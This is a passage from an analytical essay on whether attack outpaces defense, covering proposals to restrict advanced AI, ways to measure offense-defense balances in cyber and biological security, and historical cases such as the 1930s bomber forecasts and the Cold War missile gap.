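The second step is offense dominance, which the authors defend directly. They argue that developing a cure takes longer than making a pathogen, and that the pathogen keeps replicating in the meantime. They also argue that slow patching can leave known flaws in power and water systems for years or decades, for instance because the software's maker has gone out of business. Finally, they cite the Strategic Defense Initiative, the costly American attempt to build a shield against nuclear missiles, which never produced a complete defense.

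The biological part of this argument is more convincing than the infrastructure part, but Bostrom mentions two defenses that don't require a cure, outbreak monitoring and better air filters. The infrastructure part shows that defenders are slow. Hendrycks and his co-authors acknowledge that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, can resist attack better. To show that attackers will keep their advantage, they would have to compare the cost of attacking old equipment with the cost of replacing or isolating it, but their section on the balance gives no such figures. A failed missile shield is weak evidence about either pathogens or software.

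The controls they propose are narrower than a monopoly:

- Governments would track advanced AI chips much as they track enriched uranium. Sellers would need licenses, and chips could report their location and switch themselves off after a move to an unauthorized place.
- Companies would guard model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, well enough to keep out terrorists. The authors think that keeping out a superpower is implausible.
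- States would agree not to allow the publication of weights for models with the skills of an expert virologist.
- AI companies would check who their customers are, so that a legitimate virologist could use abilities that an anonymous account could not.

The authors prefer legal liability to licensing for AI developers, because good practice changes every year and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up.

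A few states and companies would still decide who gets the most dangerous abilities, but several would hold the technology, and most AI services could stay widely available. This makes it the most defensible of the three proposals, although the fourth step is uncertain. The evidence offered for chip controls is a correlation of more than 95% between the computing used to make a model and its benchmark performance. That is good evidence that a poorly equipped group could not train a leading model. But such a group would need far less hardware to run a leaked one, so chip controls would have to be combined with secure model weights, and how long both could hold is an empirical question.

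### Better defenses instead of fewer holders

Another response to a weapon is better protection against it. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued for speeding up technologies that favor defense, such as air filtering, vaccines and more secure software. He saw concentrated power as one of the dangers of AI, so he wanted protection that would not require a central authority to manage everyone.

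Bostrom had earlier proposed something similar, called differential technological development: slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. He argued that this can help even if people eventually invent everything, because the order still matters. Delaying a weapon by a month might be valuable if the defense against it were then ready first.

But he doubted that it was enough, because it cannot by itself protect people from a weapon that is much easier to develop than its countermeasure, or one that keeps its advantage however far technology advances. Buterin's proposal therefore answers the claim that defense has not caught up yet, but it would not be enough if defense could never catch up. It also leaves the practical problem of tools that help both attackers and defenders, such as models that find software flaws.

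Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) for resilience, which includes measures that limit damage regardless of who attacks or with what tool. They thought that policies meant to stop AI from spreading would be hard to enforce, concentrate power, and make society depend on a barrier that might fail. They preferred many defenses at the points where attacks take effect. For example, a model asked to write a business email often cannot detect whether the sender plans a fraud, but email filters and browser warnings can still protect the recipient.

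Resilience works well against attacks that people can survive and learn from. A hospital with good backups can recover from ransomware, whichever model the criminals used, and the backups also help after a fire. Resilience works less well against a pathogen that might kill millions before anyone could respond. The slow patching that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe is also a problem, since operators who take years to install a repair will probably take years to adopt other protections. That supports temporarily restricting at least the most dangerous abilities while operators catch up.

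### From offense dominance to control by a few

Even if all these replies failed and attack kept a large advantage, the case for concentrated control would be incomplete. It also requires that restriction works, that those who hold control are trustworthy, and that every milder remedy falls short.

Restriction works only if the dangerous ability depends on something scarce that would-be attackers cannot supply themselves. Chip controls might stop a small terrorist group, but they would do little against a large state that makes its own chips, so they target the wrong people if such a state is the most likely attacker.

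Offense dominance also makes the technology's holders more dangerous. If nobody can defend against the technology, nobody can defend against its holders, and that includes the holders' own citizens. An advocate who treats attack as unstoppable when terrorists carry it out must also treat it as unstoppable when a government does. Ordinary institutions might restrain the holders, but they would have no effective means of resistance to back them up.

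Dividing control among a few holders reduces the danger of tyranny but creates a danger of war between them. In a scenario that Bostrom calls "safe first strike", each of two powers could destroy the other by attacking first. Even if both preferred peace, each would have reason to attack before the other did. In the Cold War, nuclear submarines eased this problem because a country that struck first could still expect retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on the threat of sabotage to keep AI powers in a similar stalemate. That requires each state to detect a rival's dangerous project in time and to recognize sabotage as a limited warning rather than the start of a war.

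The last requirement involves a comparison, which invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack is 10% with no new policy, 5% with targeted measures and 4% under concentrated control. Concentrated control then reduces the risk by six percentage points compared with no new policy, but by only one compared with targeted measures. It would be a worse choice than targeted measures if it also added a yearly chance of more than 1% of an equally terrible abuse of power.

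Targeted measures can involve some concentration of control. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that not everyone could buy a synthesis machine. This would concentrate control over one step in making a pathogen, but not over AI.

An advocate could object that extinction is worse than tyranny because people can recover from tyranny. That objection is strong for ordinary tyrannies but weaker for the kind that Situational Awareness describes, in which a ruler with superintelligence removes nearly every threat that has brought down dictators.

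## How to turn "attack is unstoppable" into a claim that can be tested

Bostrom's argument and the one by Hendrycks and his co-authors both depend on offense dominance, but neither includes a measurement of it. The slogan that attack is unstoppable is too vague to test because it leaves out who is attacking, what they want and how good the target's defenses are. A teenager trying to deface a school's website and a spy agency trying to wreck a power station are both attackers, but they need very different resources.

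### What an attack costs and what it is worth

Most discussions of the offense-defense balance compare costs. In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, Rebecca Slayton (2017) argued that a useful measure must also include what each side stands to gain. She compares the value of the attack to the attacker, minus its cost, with the value of the defense to the defender, minus its cost.

She applied this to Stuxnet, a program that the United States and Israel designed to damage the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium. Some scholars had cited Stuxnet to show how easy attack is, and others to show how hard it is. According to her summary in *Author's Response to Article Review 83* (2017), the attackers probably spent hundreds of millions of dollars and Iran only tens of millions, which gave defense the advantage on cost alone. But both sides seemed to value Iran's nuclear program at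 around $10 billion a year, so neither was likely to care much about the cost.

Suppose the attackers spent $300 million and Iran spent $30 million on defense. If a year of the program is worth $10 billion, a two-week delay is worth nearly $400 million, more than the attack cost. An attack can therefore cost ten times as much as the defense and still be worth making. In a 2017 policy brief, *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, Slayton put the actual delay at less than three months.

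The cost ratio is the right measure for the claim that no defense can keep up, because that claim is about budgets. Slayton's measure is better for predicting whether anyone will attack, but it is harder to use. It requires putting a price on things like a nuclear program or a hospital's patient records, which the two sides may value very differently.

In *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace*, Brandon Valeriano (2017) objected that Stuxnet was probably an outlier because it was an enormous operation against an isolated plant that was fairly cheap to protect. Slayton replied that people also study Chernobyl, even though it wasn't typical. That is a good reason to study Stuxnet, but it doesn't make her estimate for Stuxnet a guide to the cost of ransomware.

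### Why the balance varies

Slayton concludes that a balance between offense and defense exists only between particular adversaries with particular goals. That balance depends mainly on how well each side manages complicated technology and how complicated its goal is.

She accepts that complexity helps attackers in one way. If a huge program has flaws scattered through it at random, defenders are unlikely to find them all before an attacker finds one. But a company can check for common mistakes before it releases the program, keep scanning for flaws afterwards and install updates promptly. It also has complete access to its own system, which an attacker lacks. She thinks the apparent advantage of offense comes mostly from defenders' poor management and attackers' relatively simple goals.

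Making a centrifuge fail without anyone noticing is much harder than stealing a file, because the attacker needs to know how the plant's engineers control the pressure inside it. Engineers pass much of this knowledge to each other without writing it down, so Stuxnet's designers needed traditional spying, which Slayton identifies as the operation's great expense.

This suggests that AI will make some attacks easier much faster than others. A model that writes exploits can replace some of a hacker's work, but it can't copy knowledge that exists only in an engineer's head. Theft and extortion should therefore get easier sooner than precise sabotage, which depends more on that knowledge. Sabotage requires less of it when the attacker doesn't care what breaks.

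The political scientists Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay gave a different reason for doubt in *Weaving Tangled Webs* (2015). They argued that people who think cyberspace favors offense confuse the ease of deception with the ease of attack. An intruder usually gets into a network by appearing harmless, and must keep up that appearance to stay. In a complicated, valuable network, one mistake can ruin the operation and invite retaliation, so careful attackers hold back. Defenders can also use deception, for example by setting up a honeypot, a decoy system that no legitimate user has reason to use, and treating anyone who touches it as a likely intruder.

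This argument applies better to spies than to criminals who lock a hospital's files for ransom. The criminals need to stay hidden only until they have locked the files, and they may live where no prosecutor can reach them. A small clinic is also unlikely to run decoys. AI could help either side. An attacker who can easily make thousands of attempts loses less when one fails, but a decoy might fool an automated intruder as easily as a human one.

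### Measuring narrower balances

If the balance between offense and defense depends so much on the adversaries and their goals, there may be no general balance to measure. Slayton thinks people should stop claiming that all of cyberspace favors offense. Valeriano would rather move beyond the offense-defense framework. He cites research that found little empirical support for it, and he asks how anyone could tell an offensive weapon from a defensive one. Slayton answers that she compares skills and resources instead of weapons. Attackers and defenders may use the same skills but need very different amounts of money and labor to reach their goals.

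Older offense-defense theory met similar complaints, and Glaser and Kaufmann wrote their 1998 article partly to answer critics who said that nobody could measure the balance. The best reply is to measure narrower balances. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe define a balance for a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors. They suggest two ways to measure it:

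- Choose a level of success and find the smallest investment that lets the attacker reach it. For example, how much must a criminal group spend to have an even chance of locking a hospital's patient records?
- Choose a ratio between the two budgets and see how well the attacker does. For example, how often does a group with a tenth of the hospital's security budget succeed?

A change in the offense-defense balance may be easier to measure than its present level. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) finds that scholars lean toward the view that offense has the advantage, but have not reached a consensus. It leaves that dispute open and examines which way AI might push the balance from its current state. Knowing the direction would be useful, but it could not show that defense is unable to keep up, because a defense that starts far enough ahead could stay ahead even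 if AI helps attackers more than defenders.

The data are poor in any case. Companies and governments often hide breaches, and successful intruders rarely reveal the failed attempts that were part of their costs. Valeriano thinks researchers can still build good databases because many breaches become public. He also thinks they can learn about the chances of success from war games. Slayton doubts both. In 2015 she asked an organizer of the US National Security Agency's cyber defense exercise how many attempts a successful breach took. He told her they didn't collect this information because recording every attempt would distract the attackers. He also thought the exercises were too artificial to provide good data. In automated tests of AI systems, a computer can log every attempt and its cost, but the target may still be unrealistic.

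Even with poor data, a speaker can make a claim specific enough to be proved wrong. To take an invented example, a speaker could predict that by the end of 2027, a criminal group with $50,000 and an open-weight model will succeed in more than half of its attempts to lock the patient records of hospitals that install critical patches within two weeks. Anyone who believes that attack is unstoppable should be able to substitute their own numbers and say what result would change their mind.

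### When both sides spend more

A testable claim also needs to specify how much effort each side makes. Garfinkel and Dafoe find in their models that low investment favors attackers and high investment favors defenders, and they illustrate this with a wall along a border. A wall that covers half the border is easy to go around, so a complete wall is much more than twice as useful. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, and Germany exploited the gap in 1940.

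Their model of software works in a similar way. Let N be the number of flaws in a program, and let A and D be the numbers that the attacker and the defender can expect to find. If they search independently, and neither finds everything, the attacker can expect to know about

A × (N − D) / N

flaws that the defender has missed.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each independently find any given flaw with probability p, which rises as their tools improve. If defenders patch every flaw they find in time, attackers are left with an average of 100 × p × (1 − p) usable flaws. If defenders patch only a share s of the flaws they find in time, the average is 100 × p × (1 − s × p).

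| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Usable flaws if defenders patch all their finds in time | If they patch 80% in time | If they patch half in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 9.2 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 30 | 37.5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 25.2 | 49.5 |

The speed of patching matters little when tools are weak, because defenders find few of the flaws that attackers know about, but it matters a great deal when tools are strong. As tools improve and p rises, the number of usable flaws peaks at p = 1/(2s) and then falls. If defenders patch in time only half or less of the flaws they find, p never passes that point, so every improvement in tools helps the attackers.

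A program can remain unsafe even as the number of usable flaws falls, because an attacker may need only one. Even if each side finds 99% of the flaws and defenders patch every flaw they find in time, attackers have about a 63% chance of holding at least one usable flaw. Defenders would still need other protections, such as backups and a way to isolate an infected machine.

The model also assumes that programmers add no new flaws during the search. In practice they do, so Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defense to win in the long run only if defenders can find most of the flaws in their systems faster than new ones appear.

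Another assumption is that the two sides search independently. If they use similar AI tools, they may find many of the same flaws, which favors the defender because patching those flaws takes them away from the attacker. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that attackers were unlikely to have found the same flaws as defenders, so defensive searching did little good. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model is consistent with this when both sides search very little. They consider the short-term effect of automated searching ambiguous, because more searching may help attackers at first while greater overlap helps defenders.

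More investment doesn't always help defenders in the end. It does so only if they can cover nearly every opening. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this saturation, and doubt that missile defense can reach it. Suppose a warship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, with a 90% chance of hitting. On average, one missile gets through out of ten, and ten get through out of a hundred. Far fewer than ten missiles can sink a ship, so growth on both sides favors the attacker. Enough interceptors to form a solid wall might solve this, but they would probably get in each other's way first.

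### Software, bodies and buildings

Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work. Saturation is harder to reach against pathogens than in software, because defenders have to protect people and buildings one at a time.

In the Covid-19 pandemic, most of the delay in protecting people came after the vaccine was designed. Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine within days of the publication of the virus's genome in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorize it until December, and many people around the world waited much longer for any vaccine. AI might shorten the design stage, but that was already the shortest part. In terms of the software example, defenders at first protect very few people in time, so better tools on both sides could help attackers even if the defenders' tools are excellent.

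The air filters that Bostrom mentions avoid this race. They can work against a pathogen nobody has seen before, so a society can install them before an attack, although installing them in millions of buildings would take years. The attacker's physical work, such as growing and releasing the organism, is also slow and may require practical skills that are hard to learn from text. The slowness of vaccines is therefore a reason to worry about biological attack, but establishing offense dominance also requires an estimate of the attacker's costs and delays.

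Even a temporary advantage could be enough if the victims can't recover. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* makes this argument about a possible conflict between humans and AI, pointing out that a conquered group gains little if its conqueror later loses the advantage. A deadly enough pathogen would raise the same problem, but with ordinary cyberattacks, it matters much more whether the attackers' advantage lasts.

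### What would count as evidence

Four kinds of observation would help to show whether offense dominance is lasting:

- **The cost of each successful attack on a defended target.** This should include failed attempts, and the target should have current patches and people watching for intruders. If the cost keeps falling relative to what the defender spends, that is evidence for lasting offense dominance. If it falls only for neglected targets, that is evidence against it.
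- **The time from discovering a flaw to patching it, compared with the time to exploit it.** The clock should run until most users have installed the patch, since publishing it protects nobody. It would count for lasting offense dominance if exploits kept arriving first even where organizations had automated their updates, and against it if those organizations usually patched first.
- **Losses relative to exposure.** One measure is yearly losses from attacks per $1,000 of online business, because total losses can rise simply when more business moves online. A sustained rise in this rate would count for lasting offense dominance, and a flat or falling rate would count against it, provided that defenders were not spending ever more to keep it down.
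- **Whether the advantage persists after defenders adopt the same tools.** Researchers could compare attackers' success rates before defenders get a new model and a year after they start using it. If the rate stays high among defenders who use the model well, that is strong evidence for lasting offense dominance. If it returns to its earlier level, the attackers probably had only a head start.

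## The bomber and the missile gap: two inflated claims of unstoppable attack

People who claim that an attack is unstoppable seldom give numbers that can be checked later. In the 1930s, though, British planners forecast how many people German bombers would kill in the first weeks of a war. Around 1960, American intelligence agencies forecast how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union would soon have. Both forecasts were far too high, although part of each claim was true.

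### Baldwin's speech

On 10 November 1932, the House of Commons debated disarmament. Clement Attlee, speaking for the Labour opposition, said there was no defense against air warfare and that it would wipe out civilization unless nations restrained it. Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister then in the Cabinet as Lord President of the Council, closed the debate for the government with a similar warning. According to Hansard, the official record of Parliament, he said no power on earth could protect the man in the street, because "the bomber will always get through".

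He argued that bombers would fly at 20,000 feet or higher, so defenders would have to watch an enormous volume of air. He asked the House to imagine 100 cubic miles of cloud and fog, and to calculate how many aircraft defenders would need there to have much chance of catching an intruder. Measured up to 20,000 feet, that volume covers only about 26 square miles of ground, and Greater London covered about 750. He concluded that the only defense was to attack, which meant killing the enemy's women and children faster than the enemy killed one's own.

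Air strategists had been teaching this for a decade. The Italian general Giulio Douhet argued in *The Command of the Air* (1921) that an air force could wreck an enemy's cities until the population demanded peace, and that money spent on air defense was wasted. Hugh Trenchard, who led Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF) through the 1920s, claimed without good evidence that the effect of bombing on morale outweighed the physical damage by twenty to one. The physicist Patrick Blackett (1962), in *Studies of War*, found that experts were already forecasting the devastation of cities from the air in 1912.

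Baldwin considered the possible remedies and rejected most of them. He thought that if countries limited the size of aircraft, scientists would design smaller and more powerful bombs. A ban on bombing civilians would fail because an enemy had to destroy the places that made munitions, and he expected any desperate country to break such a ban. He also thought it impossible to give up flying, because mankind had never given up an invention. His one hope was to abolish air forces and control civil aviation so closely that nobody could turn airliners into bombers, but he was not sure this was feasible.

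The Taranaki Daily News' *Horrors of War* (1932) reported that Baldwin's voice trembled and that all parts of the House cheered him. He asked for no new bombers, and this is stronger evidence of his sincerity than his manner. The House then rejected Labour's motion by 402 votes to 44 and approved the government's existing policy of seeking disarmament by agreement. Both front benches believed in the threat, but neither asked for emergency powers.

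### How planners reached 600,000 dead

Officials who had to order hospital beds and coffins needed a number. Richard Titmuss (1950), in *The Expected Attack*, a chapter of the British official history of the war, describes how they got one:

1. The Air Staff took the 16 night raids that German airplanes made on London in 1917 and 1918. It divided the casualties by the tons of bombs, got 52, and rounded this to 50 casualties per ton. It assumed that a third of them would die.
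2. It estimated how much an enemy air force could drop. The figure rose from 100 tons on the first day and less thereafter, in the 1924 estimate, to 644 tons a day in 1937, when the expected enemy was Germany.
3. Other departments multiplied the two figures.

In 1937 a government committee used this method to estimate the cost of compensating victims. It assumed 600,000 dead and 1.2 million injured in sixty days, equivalent to about 600 tons of bombs a day at 50 casualties per ton.

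The weak point was the figure of 50 casualties per ton. In another chapter, *The Expected Consequences*, Titmuss shows that it came from about 21 tons of bombs, and that two of the 16 raids accounted for over 40% of the casualties. British anti-aircraft shells caused 130 of the 1,088 casualties, and a rush to a shelter caused 28. Without these, and with the slightly larger bomb tonnage given in the official history of the air war, the rate falls from 52 to about 38. Planners had some reason to count people hurt by British shells, since they would need hospital beds too. But the fixed rate ignored that people would leave a city under attack, so later bombs would hit fewer of them.

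By 1937 most senior officials in the civil departments no longer knew where the figure of 50 casualties per ton of bombs came from. The Ministry of Health could not dispute the Air Staff's estimates, so it used them to calculate a need for between 1 million and 2.8 million hospital beds.

Spain supplied better evidence before the war began. The Home Office first raised its figure to 72 casualties per ton because of a few terrible raids on Barcelona in March 1938. About six months after it adopted that figure, it received data on 730 tons of bombs dropped on the city over nearly the whole civil war. The rate was 17 per ton. Titmuss could not tell whether the other ministries ever saw this, or what anyone made of it. It was almost exactly right, as he shows in *Arithmetic of Stress*:

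| | Forecast before the war | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Casualties per ton of bombs in large cities | 50 to 72 | 15 to 20 |
| Bombs on London from piloted aircraft | About 10,000 tons in two weeks | Less than 10,000 tons in the whole war |
| Civilians killed in Britain | 600,000 in sixty days | About 60,000 in the whole war |

The Blitz, the main German bombing campaign, killed roughly 43,000 of those civilians between September 1940 and May 1941. That is about a fourteenth of the forecast, in eight months rather than two. The forecast implied 300,000 deaths a month, but even in the worst month of the war, bombing killed or seriously wounded a little over 16,000 people, according to *Facing Armageddon* (2008), from the history blog Airminded.

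Officials and doctors also expected panic. In 1938 a group of eminent psychiatrists warned that mental casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one, and London's police commissioner asked for some 17,000 troops to control the crowds. According to a review of Titmuss in The Spectator (1950), psychiatrists found their consulting rooms deserted when the bombs fell.

The Ministry of Health had issued a million burial forms in April 1939, but the scale of homelessness surprised the authorities. The bombs drove 35 people out of their homes for every civilian they killed, and by June 1941 about 2.25 million people had been homeless for at least some time.

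### What radar, fighters and shelters changed

Baldwin's argument depended on defenders having to search the sky. In February 1935 British scientists showed that an aircraft reflects radio waves strongly enough for a receiver on the ground to detect it. By 1940 a chain of radar stations watched the southern and eastern coasts. Operators telephoned the positions of approaching aircraft to a central room, where staff combined the reports. Controllers then directed fighters to the raiders by radio. The fighters could wait on the ground until controllers knew where to send them. The new Hurricane and Spitfire were also fast enough to catch a bomber.

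Such a defense can work without stopping most of the bombers. If it shoots down 10% of the attackers on each raid, for example, nine out of ten bombers get through every time, but only about 35% of the original force remains after ten raids. In September 1940, daylight losses helped persuade the German air force to switch mainly to night raids.

Baldwin was largely right about night raids. British fighters seldom found a bomber in the dark until they began carrying effective radar in 1941, and most night raiders reached their targets. British and American bombers later got through to German and Japanese cities and killed hundreds of thousands of people. The mistake was to infer that a country would collapse within weeks once bombers got through.

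Titmuss gives several reasons why Britain did not. Germany dropped less than expected and did not attack at the outbreak of war, which left time to prepare. Shelters and evacuation helped, and moving people even a few miles from the center of London greatly reduced their risk. But he thinks much of the difference came from bad statistics and an exaggerated idea of German strength, so civil defense does not explain all of it.

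Baldwin's claim that defenders could not find bombers was reasonable in 1932, when nobody had a working air defense radar and Britain's best means of detecting distant aircraft was a set of concrete mirrors that collected sound. He went further than the evidence when he treated this as permanent. Winston Churchill complained that the speech had caused alarm without offering a solution, and in March 1933 he urged the government to concentrate on air defense "with great vigour", as the Wairarapa Age, a New Zealand newspaper, reported. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane (1938), in *ARP*, pointed out that a shelter could be useful even if the largest bomb would destroy it, because most bombs were much smaller.

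Fear of the bomber also helped produce the defense against it. In 1934 an Air Ministry official, A. P. Rowe, warned that Britain would probably lose the next war unless scientists found a new way to stop aircraft. The ministry set up a scientific committee, which included Blackett, and the radar experiment followed within weeks of its first meeting. Following Douhet's advice to spend nothing on air defense would have helped make his prediction come true.

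### The uses of the bomber threat

Trenchard stood to gain from the claim. After the First World War the army and navy wanted their aircraft back, and the RAF needed a task that neither could perform. If bombing alone could decide a war, Britain needed a separate air force. The RAF kept its independence, but the claim brought in less money than one might expect. Baldwin noted in 1932 that Britain had never completed even the modest expansion it had planned a decade earlier. RAF leaders probably believed what they said, since they built their own force around bombers and resisted spending on fighters.

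Politicians drew opposite conclusions from Baldwin's sentence. Airminded's *It's that quote again* (2019) describes a later debate in which neither side questioned it. Baldwin took it to prove that Britain needed as many aircraft as its rivals, while Labour took it to prove that building them was futile.

The threat also encouraged restraint toward Germany. Churchill wrote after the war that ministers had to imagine "the most frightful scenes of ruin and slaughter in London" if they quarreled with Hitler. Shortly before the Munich crisis of 1938, in which Britain agreed to let Germany take part of Czechoslovakia, the head of Bomber Command told Neville Chamberlain that his force was virtually useless, according to the Bomber Command Museum Archives. Britain therefore could not rely on the counterattack that Baldwin had called the only defense. In September 1938, the German general whose air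 fleet would have had to bomb Britain reported that he lacked the means for a decisive campaign, but British ministers did not know this. They had other reasons to avoid war, including the weakness of the army and the reluctance of the Dominions, so it is hard to say how much the fear of bombing influenced them.

The boldest use of the claim was to argue for putting aviation under international control. At the disarmament conference that opened in Geneva in February 1932, France proposed placing civil aviation under an international body and reserving heavy bombers for the League of Nations. The plan would have concentrated control, and Attlee supported the part about civil aviation. A week after Baldwin's speech, the British government proposed a thorough study of whether such control was practical. But Baldwin told the Commons that it must not hamper the development of flying (Hansard,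 1933). Britain also wanted to keep the right to bomb for what it called police purposes in outlying regions, which in practice meant parts of its empire.

The plan would have required countries to give up a weapon and a promising industry, and to trust whoever controlled the international force. Germany left the conference in October 1933, and the plan failed. The historian Waqar Zaidi, in *Technological Internationalism and World Order* (2021), traces the idea of international control from aviation to the proposals for atomic energy after 1945.

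### The Gaither report and the missile estimates

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. A month later a committee set up under the lawyer H. Rowan Gaither warned President Eisenhower in a secret report that by 1959 Soviet missiles might be able to destroy American bombers on the ground. The committee recommended spending about $44 billion over five years, roughly a full year's defense budget, with more than half going to fallout shelters. Eisenhower turned down most of the spending, but the report's conclusions soon leaked to the press.

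The argument over the "missile gap" then turned on how many missiles the Soviet Union would have. The American intelligence agencies answered in National Intelligence Estimates, joint judgments in which any agency could record a dissent. The numbers for 1960 and 1961 below count missiles on launchers, ready to fire:

| Date of estimate | Main estimate for mid-1961 | Air Force figure for mid-1961 | Main estimate for mid-1963 | Air Force figure for mid-1963 |
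|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 500 missiles possible | No separate figure | No figure | No figure |
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | 350–450 | 640 |
| August 1960 | 150 | 200 | 400 | 700 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | 50 | 75–125 | 250 |

The 1957 figure comes from the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), an internal review of the agency's mistake. The figure describes what the Soviet Union could have built, but is easy to misread as a prediction. In August 1960, the Army and Navy were closer to the truth than the CIA, expecting 50 launchers by mid-1961, according to *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). Even the September 1961 figure was somewhat high, and most later accounts put the real number at about four.

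In February 1960 the Air Force disagreed with the other agencies mainly about later years. Its figure for mid-1961 was inside the main range, but it expected the Soviet Union to have 880 missiles on launchers by mid-1964. According to the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, which prints the estimate, the Air Force's numbers were higher because it believed that Soviet leaders wanted "decisive military superiority". Most of the other agencies thought those leaders would settle for a strong deterrent and the ability to strike first if war seemed imminent. Nobody could check the Air Force's view of Soviet intentions by counting missiles.

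### Estimating without evidence

The analysts had learned a good deal about how the Soviet missile worked by monitoring test flights, but they knew very little about how many missiles the Soviet Union had built or where it kept them. In the August 1960 estimate, published in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, they admitted that they could not positively identify a single operational launch site apart from the test range. Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that drafted the estimates, wrote in February 1961 that the evidence on production and deployment was "fragmentary and equivocal". He would have preferred to give no numbers, but thought the threat was too important to leave them out.

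They filled the gap partly by asking what a Soviet planner would want. In February 1960 they calculated that 400 to 500 missiles on launchers in mid-1961 would give a very high assurance of severely damaging the bomber bases and unprotected missile sites of the American Strategic Air Command (SAC). They then judged how far the Soviet Union would go toward building such a force. This was a reasonable way to think about Soviet aims, but it could not reveal that the first Soviet missile was too cumbersome to deploy in large numbers, which was apparently why Soviet leaders decided around 1958 to build only a few and wait for a better one.

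The Army's intelligence chief objected that the failure to find launch sites was itself evidence, and that ignoring it led to "unrealistic over-estimation". The CIA's review confirms that analysts refused to take the absence of firm evidence as a sign that there were no missiles. The strength of that sign depends on how much of the country they had searched. Suppose that 20 sites were scattered at random across the likely areas. A search of 10% of those areas would miss all 20 about 12% of the time, but a search of half would miss them all about one time in a million. American spy planes had photographed only a small part of the Soviet Union, so photographs that showed no launch sites were weak evidence that there were none.

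Analysts had recently made a similar mistake about Soviet heavy bombers. The *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, written by the president's son, compares two estimates. In 1957 the agencies expected the Soviets to have 400 to 600 bombers by 1960, but a year later they cut this to between 100 and 200.

### A gap in numbers, with no defense on either side

Nobody in this dispute thought that the United States could shoot down ICBMs. The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* notes that there was no defense against them once they were in flight, and the satellite photographs did not change that. Attrition, which helped defeat the German air force, would not have worked either, because a missile flies only once.

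The fear was that the Soviet Union would have enough missiles to destroy American bombers and missiles before they could leave the ground. The United States would then be unable to retaliate and would lose the threat that was supposed to prevent war. The remedies were to keep some bombers in the air, put missiles in hardened underground silos and hide others in submarines. These measures protected the ability to retaliate, but they could not save a city from a missile already on its way.

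The September 1961 estimate, in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), describes the 10 to 25 Soviet launchers as still a grave threat to a number of American cities, but only a limited threat to the forces that would retaliate. It was still true that an attack could not be stopped, even though the claim of a missile gap had collapsed.

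### Kennedy, the Air Force and the satellites

John F. Kennedy had attacked the Eisenhower administration over the missile gap since 1958, and he made American weakness a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign. The charge helped him, though nobody can show that it decided the very close election. Kennedy presented a disputed estimate as if it were settled. According to the Military Wiki, the CIA director, Allen Dulles, briefed him on the conflicting estimates in July 1960. The briefing does not show that Kennedy knew the gap was false, because the main official estimate still predicted that by mid-1961 the Soviet Union would have far more missiles than the United States planned to have.

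Eisenhower had photographs from U-2 spy planes that gave him reason to doubt the missile gap, but he would not reveal them. His critics therefore could not check his reassurances, and he had a political motive to reassure them because his party faced an election.

The Air Force gained too, because a large Soviet force was an argument for a large American one. Weapons and Warfare, a military history blog, accuses the Air Force's intelligence chief of exploiting the scare to raise the budget. His motive is harder to prove than his service's interest. He kept to a high estimate even after the satellite photographs had persuaded everyone else, which fits either stubborn belief or self-interest. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, so they had a similar budgetary reason to prefer low estimates.

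The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev also benefited for a while. He boasted about his missiles, and a rival that overestimated them was more likely to treat him with caution.

Satellite photographs corrected the estimates of Soviet missile strength. The first successful Corona spy satellite returned its film in August 1960, and further missions in the summer of 1961 photographed much more of the Soviet Union. By September, analysts had good coverage of more than half the areas where missiles were most likely to be. They had identified deployment sites for the first time and ruled out many suspected sites. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who spied for the West, supplied documents about the missile program's difficulties.

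The American buildup continued anyway. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, said as early as February 1961 that there was no sign of a large Soviet effort to build ICBMs, but the administration later deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. It could point to other reasons, including the growth analysts still expected. It also resisted much larger demands, including one from SAC for about 10,000 Minuteman missiles, according to the military writer John Gresham.

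Later in the 1960s, the large Soviet buildup that the agencies had predicted too early did arrive, but by then analysts were underestimating it. According to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, they failed to see how much the Soviet leadership would sacrifice to match or exceed the American missile force.

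## Belief in the offensive before 1914

Before the First World War, Europe's generals believed that attack was the stronger way to wage war, for their enemies as well as for themselves, and they planned accordingly. Their mistake was broader than that of British planners in the 1930s and American analysts around 1960, who overestimated what one particular enemy could do. Van Evera (1984), in *The Cult of the Offensive*, argued that the generals' belief was a principal cause of the war. If he is right, leaders who wrongly believe that offense is dominant can expose people to many of the dangers of real offense dominance.

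According to Van Evera, the inventions of the previous decades mostly helped defenders. Fast-firing rifles, machine guns and barbed wire made crossing open ground deadly, and a defender could bring up reserves by rail while the attackers advanced on foot. The American Civil War, the Boer War and the Russo-Japanese War had all shown signs of this. The lesson was less obvious then than it seems now, because Japan won its war by attacking entrenched Russians, although with very heavy casualties.

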